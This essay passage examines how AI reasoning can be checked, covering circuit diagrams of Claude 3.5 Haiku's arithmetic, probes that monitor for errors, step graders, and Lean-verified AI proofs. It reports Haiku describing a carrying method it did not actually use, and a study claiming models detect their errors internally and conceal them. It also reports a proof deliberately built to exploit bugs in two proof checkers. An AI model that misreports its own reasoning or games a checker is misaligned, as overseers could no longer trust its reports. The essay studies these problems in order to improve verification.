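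Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million artificial features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the active features, with lines between those that affected each other. When Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

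A graph of a substitute model may not match the real one, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, and Haiku answered Sacramento. Researchers test written reasoning in much the same way, but here the model had never written the step down.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

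A pilot using the slide-rule side of an E6B also combines a rough estimate with more exact digits. The pilot uses the estimate to place the decimal point, while the model uses its estimate to determine the tens digit.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to add in one way and learns to describe addition in another, by imitating descriptions in its training text.

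The description is still a correct argument that 36 + 59 = 95, and a reader can check it. It would be much less useful for diagnosing a wrong answer. If the rough path had come out near 82, the model might have answered 85, and someone who believed the description would wrongly conclude that it had failed to carry the one. But Haiku gave this explanation after answering in a single word, so the example doesn't show that a chain of thought written before an answer would be equally misleading.

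To test whether the two paths mattered, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, with the correct tens digit but the last digit it would get from adding 9 and 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although one might have expected 92, since 6 and 6 make 12. So the paths do separate work, as the graph suggested, but the account of the last digit is incomplete.

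The researchers found a clearer result in a text with no written sum. Haiku was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and Haiku predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

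### Numbers on circles

Some trained networks get exact digits by adding angles. The best-understood example, much smaller than a language model, is a one-layer network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, much as a clock drops 12 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

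Doing this with angles means spacing the numbers evenly around a circle, 3.186° apart. 100 is at 318.58° and 20 is at 63.72°. The two angles add up to 382.30°, which is one full turn plus 22.30°, the position of 7.

On a single circle, as on a slide rule, the correct answer is easy to confuse with the ones right beside it. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the circle above, 7 would score 1 and 8 would score 0.998, so a tiny disturbance could make the network output 8.

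The network avoids this by using five circles with the numbers in different orders. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on one circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. If all five circles count equally, 7 gets a total score of 5 and 8 gets about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Without the components for these five circles, the network did no better than guessing. Removing the other 95% of the components slightly improved its performance.

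The method resembles a circular slide rule, where angles also add, but the resemblance is limited.

| | Circular slide rule | Network adding modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the angles | Multiplies the numbers | Adds the numbers |
| A full turn drops | A factor of ten | 113 |
| Spacing of the numbers | Logarithmic | Even |
| Circles used | One | Five |
| Where the scale came from | A person designed it | Training produced it |
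| Who can see it | The user | Researchers, after analysing the network |

The network's circles are patterns in lists of numbers rather than physical objects, and they look like circles only when a researcher plots the right combinations of numbers. Nobody programmed the network to use them. It first memorised the sums in its training data, then developed the general method as training went on. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier research found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same task. Someone who has learned to interpret one network may therefore be unable to interpret the next.

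### The helix in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also arrange numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number by its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a line ordered by size. Combining the line with the circle that repeats every 10 numbers makes a helix, like a spiral staircase with 46 directly above 36.

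On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each number is 36° further round than the one before. The number 36 is therefore at 216° and 59 is at 324°, which add up to 540°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 180°, the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the same sum comes to 342°, the position of 95. This looks a lot like the division of work in Haiku, where one part computes the last digit exactly and another tracks the size of the answer, although these are different models.

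To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with one number changed, such as 20 + 59 instead of 36 + 59. They then inserted the activations that the helix formula predicts for 36 and measured how far the model shifted towards answering 95. Across many such sums, the predicted activations had about 86% of the effect of the model's real ones. For multiplying by 1.5, they had only about 66%, so the helix describes the model's addition better than its multiplication.

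Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for each of the two numbers and one for their sum, but couldn't isolate how the model gets from the first two to the third. They suspect it uses the trigonometric formulas for adding angles.

They also mention slide rules, but contrast them with the helix. They liken the helix to decimal digits, and the slide rule to a simpler method that adds lengths along a single line. They think models use circles because positions along the line are too imprecise. Their comparison seems as reasonable as the one with the E6B. The helix adds angles like a circular slide rule, but it also has a separate circle for the last digit, which a slide rule can't always show.

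Later work suggests these patterns are common. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports them in different language models, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes 28 units in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that use the patterns to compute sums.

Researchers have also started to explain wrong answers this way. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) interprets a digit that is one too low as a sign that the model lost a carry internally, and a digit that is one too high as a sign that it carried when it shouldn't have. This is partly an assumption, because the researchers infer the carry from the wrong digit. According to *Close enough?* (2026), another team attributes such mistakes to noise, which pushes the model's internal signal for a carry over the boundary between two digits.

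Larger models make similar mistakes on long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading models from 2025 and found that two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model carried wrongly in a borderline case, where the digits added up to 9 or 10. In the other, it shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding, so that 560 might count as 5,600. This has the same effect as a misplaced decimal point, the gross error that E6B instructors worry about.

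### Can a probe detect a wrong answer?

A monitor might be able to warn that a calculation has gone wrong without explaining the calculation. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small model, using sums of three-digit numbers. The probes used the activations just before the model gave its answer. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, most of the probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy. Other probes could usually recover the correct first digit of the sum from the activations, even when the model was about to write a different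 one.

The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong. Most of these answers were far off, and all but one had the wrong hundreds digit.

The probes also worked on school word problems without further training. They were about 85% accurate when the model wrote each step as an equation in a fixed format. When it wrote in ordinary prose, the best probe was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

These accuracies would be less impressive in normal use, because errors are rare. The model gets only about 1% of three-digit sums wrong, or 104 in 10,000. A probe that correctly classified 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones would catch about 99 of those 104 errors, but it would also flag about 495 correct answers, so five out of six warnings would be false alarms.

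Warning the model did not help much either. Sun and colleagues used a probe to flag steps in the word problems, then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. The model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps that the probe had flagged, or 11.8%, with the best of five wordings. It also left unchanged all 22 correct steps that the probe had flagged by mistake. A person who received the same 200 warnings could redo the calculations on a calculator and correct all 178 errors.

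Newer studies cover larger models and harder problems, and their results differ on how much probes add. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with up to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each probe's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probe for the largest model scored 0.977, but only on the 100 problems used to develop it. On 200 new problems, the probe for a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.953. When asked, that model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones, so its own ratings gave little warning of errors.

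Yuan and colleagues' claim that models detect their errors internally and conceal them is a strong way to describe a statistical pattern. The activations may partly reflect how hard a problem is, which would predict errors even if the model had not detected any. To control for difficulty, they compared several attempts at the same problem. In four models, the probes still scored wrong attempts as more likely to contain errors, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong attempts. The difference did not appear in a model trained to reason at length.

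The written reasoning may contain much of the same warning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a program that used only features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. On the same scale, the probe scored 0.81 for each of two reasoning models, and the text program scored 0.78 for one and 0.77 for the other.

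They also tested whether probes could find the step where a solution failed. To identify that step, they restarted each wrong solution several times from each of many points to find the point after which the model hardly ever recovered. No individual probe they tested located this step more accurately than a simple rule that guessed a late step from the length of the solution. In the larger model, the probe that predicted whether the answer was right also missed 81% of the solutions that had failed in this way. Probes can therefore give some warning that an answer is wrong, but so far they are poor at showing which step failed.

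Errors are hard to fix even when the warning is reliable. When Yuan and colleagues told two models to try again only on the solutions that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just one percentage point. Taking the most common answer from 12 attempts worked much better, raising the smaller model's accuracy from 60% to 75%. This method also doesn't require access to activations.

### How much can a circuit diagram show?

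Circuits might locate errors better than probes because they break the calculation into parts. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a graph for every step of the model's reasoning and trained a program to judge from the graph's structure whether the step was right. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the program scored 0.92 for arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best method without graphs. On school word problems, the scores were 0.70 and 0.63.

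False alarms would still be a problem. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the program would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% of those in word problems. The signs of an error also differed between types of task. In a few cases, the researchers corrected the model's reasoning by adjusting single features, which a probe can't do. But they call the method too computationally intensive for practical checking.

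A program judged these graphs, using statistics such as how many features were active. On an E6B, a pilot who reverses the wind can see that the pencil mark is on the wrong side. Nobody has shown that a wrong sum looks wrong to a person reading a circuit diagram, and none of these studies measured how many errors people caught using such diagrams.

Reading the diagrams takes expertise, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn. People also have to name the features, and they can get the names wrong. Anthropic's researchers at first thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They could correct this by checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there is no complete list of cases to check for a feature that seems to represent a medical symptom or a legal argument.

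The diagrams are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their substitute model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so some influences appear in the diagram only as unexplained errors. It also copies which earlier words the original model draws on, without explaining why. If a model working on a wind problem used the wind speed where it needed the airspeed, the diagram might show the wrong number entering the calculation but not why the model used it.

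Most people who use a commercial model such as Claude couldn't make such a diagram anyway, because they have no access to its activations.

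## What changes when a machine checks each step?

Someone who only needs to know whether a model's argument is right can check the written steps and ignore the model's hidden computation. People do this badly when there are a hundred steps, but a machine doesn't get tired. How many errors it catches depends on the kind of checker. Another language model can estimate whether each step is correct. Running the calculation as code makes the arithmetic exact, and a proof assistant accepts only steps that follow by fixed rules.

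### Grading steps with a language model

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published PRM800K, a large set of mathematics solutions in which people had labelled individual steps as right or wrong. A model trained on such labels learns to estimate the probability that a new step is right. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 82%, but if the model gives one of those steps 10% instead, the score drops to 8%. Developers can use these scores to choose among several attempts at a problem, or to reward good steps during training.

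In a common test, the grader gets a wrong solution and must identify the first wrong step, since later steps may only repeat the mistake. An answer counts only if it names exactly that step. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models this way on 1,002 wrong solutions to school word problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems from PRM800K. They also tried giving the models a correct solution, either to compare with the wrong one or to use in writing a corrected version of it first. The table shows the results for a general model and for one trained specifically to solve mathematics problems.

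| What the model had | GPT-4o, school problems | GPT-4o, harder problems | Qwen2.5-72B-Math, school problems | Qwen2.5-72B-Math, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution only | 54.5% | 39.3% | 45.0% | 21.9% |
| Correct solution as well | 63.6% | 43.7% | 30.4% | 28.5% |
| Its own corrected version as well | 64.6% | 49.4% | 19.1% | 21.5% |

Guessing would score 18.3% on the school problems and 9.5% on the harder ones, so the models did better than chance. But even when given the correct solution, GPT-4o missed more than a third of the errors in the school problems.

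The mathematics model did worse on school problems when it had more help. When it wrote a corrected version, it often left the first wrong step in place and added new errors later, so that the solution still ended in the right answer. In one case, it could solve the same step correctly on its own. Across all six models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the mistake in someone else's solution.

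These models date from 2024, and current models are far better at mathematics, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a grader would do now. The test also used only wrong solutions, so it didn't measure false alarms. False alarms were still a problem for a newer model, GPT-5.2, when it checked the reasoning behind Spanish translations for errors.

Even a better grader's approval would not prove that a step is correct. If the grader learned the same wrong formula as the model it is grading, it will approve the step that uses that formula.

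### Running the calculation as code

A model can also write a short program and let a computer run it. The computer does the arithmetic exactly, which avoids the lost carries and shifted digits that language models produce when they add long numbers themselves. If the model copies the result correctly into its answer, the reader can be sure that the program shown produced it.

But the computer will also run a wrong formula. If the model adds the headwind in the FAA wind problem instead of subtracting it, the program returns 145 knots rather than 88, with no warning. Someone still has to read the code to catch this kind of error, although students found wrong steps more often in code-like solutions than in plain text.

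Testing the program on a known answer might not expose the error either, because a test covers only the cases someone tries. On the flight with the wind exactly across the course, there is no headwind to add or subtract, so the faulty program gives the correct 98 knots.

### Steps that follow by rule

A proof can cover every case at once. For example, adding two even numbers always gives an even number. An even number is twice a whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number.

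| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| a = 2k | a is even |
| b = 2m | b is even |
| a + b = 2k + 2m | put the first two steps together |
| 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) | take out the common factor |
| a + b is even | it is twice the whole number k + m |

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts each of these steps because a rule permits it. Suppose the fourth step instead said 2k + 2m = 2(k × m). Trying it with 4 + 4, where k and m are both 2, would not reveal the error, because both sides equal 8. A program that used this formula would also pass a test on those numbers. Lean rejects the step because no rule leads from one side to the other. The equation fails for 2 + 4, where k is 1 and m is 2, because the right side equals 4 instead of 6.

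Lean also rejects true steps if their justification doesn't work. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) includes a picture of an unfinished proof that no fraction squared equals 2. Lean has accepted the step that writes the fraction as a numerator over a denominator. The next step cites a library fact to show that the two have no common factor, and Lean has underlined that step in red. The claim is true, because Lean keeps fractions in lowest terms, so the fault must be in the attempted proof.

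Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every proof, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The rest of the software, and any AI model that uses it, can suggest steps, but only the kernel can approve them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

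Whether Lean accepts a proof depends only on the steps in the file, as an E6B's answer depends only on how the pilot set the scales. With a chain of thought, the answer doesn't depend only on the written steps. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is no less certain if the model found the proof by a lucky guess or by a method nobody understands. The model also can't make a working kernel accept an invalid step, just as an E6B user can't make the scales add angles incorrectly.

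Unlike the E6B, though, a proof assistant doesn't need its user to look at the steps.

### A proof of 73,000 lines

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities that look almost the same, the permanent and the determinant. For example, in a square table with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, there are six ways to pick three numbers so that each row and each column is used once. The products of these sets are 45, 84, 96, 105, 72 and 48. The permanent adds all six products, which gives 450. The determinant adds the first three and subtracts the others, which gives 0 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

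A table with 20 rows and columns has more than two quintillion such products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand operations, because the minus signs let many terms cancel. Under the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). Any fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰, equals 2 to the power of a constant times log n. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

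*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. That is about a thousand lines of Lean per page. The Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) puts OpenAI's version at about 440,000 lines. Reading Anthropic's Lean version at one line every ten seconds would take a person about 200 hours, and the spreadsheet experiments suggest that the reader would miss many of the errors.

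In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers the Lean versions a much stronger guarantee than mathematicians normally expect from a published paper. By contrast, three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

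### Can the checker be wrong?

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help, and Lean accepted it. According to the conjecture, if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid because it used a gap in the kernel that made it possible to prove a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

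Lean users can also run a proof through a second, independently written checker, much as a hospital might check a calculator's dose on a nomogram. But the false disproof also passed a week-old version of the main outside checker, which had an unrelated bug. It had been built to exploit the bugs in both checkers. Calculations that treat the checkers' errors as independent don't apply when a person or program is searching for a proof that both will wrongly accept.

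Breitner says he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs without being asked to, but Lean's developers have added more checkers anyway. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory contains none. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. In November, people used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still make it fail, so there is also a version in another programming language. These precautions make it unlikely that a false proof will be accepted by accident.

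### Programs that cannot crash

Machine-checked proofs can also cover software that people use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs rely on. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for a proof assistant called Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

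The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't try every input, since there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs just ten bytes long. The researchers automatically turned the existing tests into precise statements for Claude to prove, and its proofs cover every input below 64 megabytes. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let data overflow the memory set aside for it.

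EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 ways into the libraries and show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the proofs are about the compiled code, which is what the processor runs. This is a strength because a proof about the source code would miss errors introduced when that code is compiled.

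A program that doesn't crash can still give the wrong answer. Proofs like these could succeed even for a flight-planning program that adds the headwind instead of subtracting it. To rule out that error, someone would have to state what the right groundspeed is and have Claude prove that the program always returns it. Claude did something similar for zlib, the data compression code in the Linux kernel, by proving that it follows a published standard, but few programs have a standard that precise.

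### Proving the wrong thing

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check whether that statement is what the author meant. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but lets a, b and c be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, and the mistake shows up as soon as someone tries.

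Mistakes that make a statement weaker are more dangerous, because the machine still accepts the proof. Of 290 papers in OpenAI's October batch that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, as Xena points out, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code proved the conjecture.

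The gap can be smaller. Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which set a limit on how fast any program could solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker result than its paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), though Fortnow still considers the hypothesis disproved. For Anthropic's version, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The Lean proof doesn't depend on that comparison, but readers are again relying on a language model's opinion that it proves what the paper announces.

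An expert can usually read the statement quickly, but some statements rest on long definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a type of mathematical structure, and its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that those definitions are correct is that an AI system proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence that the definitions didn't leave a group off the list, because the claim that the list is complete would then be false and unprovable. But if they had let in something that doesn't belong, the claim would be weaker and still true, so the proof would not reveal the mistake.

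Someone could also change a definition on purpose. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote small files in which Lean appears to confirm that 2 + 2 = 5. Some of these tricks pass every automatic check, including one by a second checker, and a person can catch them only by checking what the symbols mean in that file.

A formal proof that passes the checker may still not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two don't match for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, though this worst-case result doesn't mean that translations of ordinary papers usually go wrong. If the Lean statement is the right one, the theorem holds even if the paper's argument has a gap, but the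 mismatch matters to someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 didn't match the method it had used.

A pilot has the same responsibility to enter the wind correctly. If the pilot enters a northerly wind as a southerly one, Lean could confirm a proof of the resulting heading, and the aircraft would still miss its destination. A proof of the fuel calculation for Flight 143 could also have started from 1.77 and reached the wrong amount without an invalid step.

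### What nobody can state precisely

Some reasoning can't yet go into a proof assistant because nobody has written the definitions it needs. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean beyond the standard library. This obstacle is shrinking quickly now that AI models write definitions as well as proofs, although people still have to check that the definitions are the right ones.

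Outside mathematics and software, checking is often difficult because people can't say exactly what they want. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) writes about a tool for checking designs in which many things happen at once. He points out that you need a property before you can verify it, and that some properties can't be expressed in the tool. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) similarly think that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty will be in choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this kind of help, but the evidence from the 123 libraries supports their view. The researchers could turn existing tests into statements about crashes, but nobody had a ready-made statement of what most of the libraries should do.

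Other reasoning depends on facts about the world. Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts, borrows Descartes's argument that people can't demand the same certainty about the world as in mathematics, because they learn about it through their senses, which can mislead them. A proof assistant can check that a diagnosis follows from a list of symptoms and a set of medical rules, but not that the doctor noticed every symptom or that the rules suit the patient. It can't determine whether *plumilla* is the right Spanish word for a chick's down, or when a film came out, unless someone supplies the answer as an assumption.

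Many everyday questions mix calculation with judgment. Lean could check the fuel needed to reach a 2,500-foot strip and, given figures for the aircraft's weight and brakes, whether the landing distance fits. But whether the pilot should choose that strip over a longer runway nearby depends on how much risk is worth taking, and there is no agreed formula for that.
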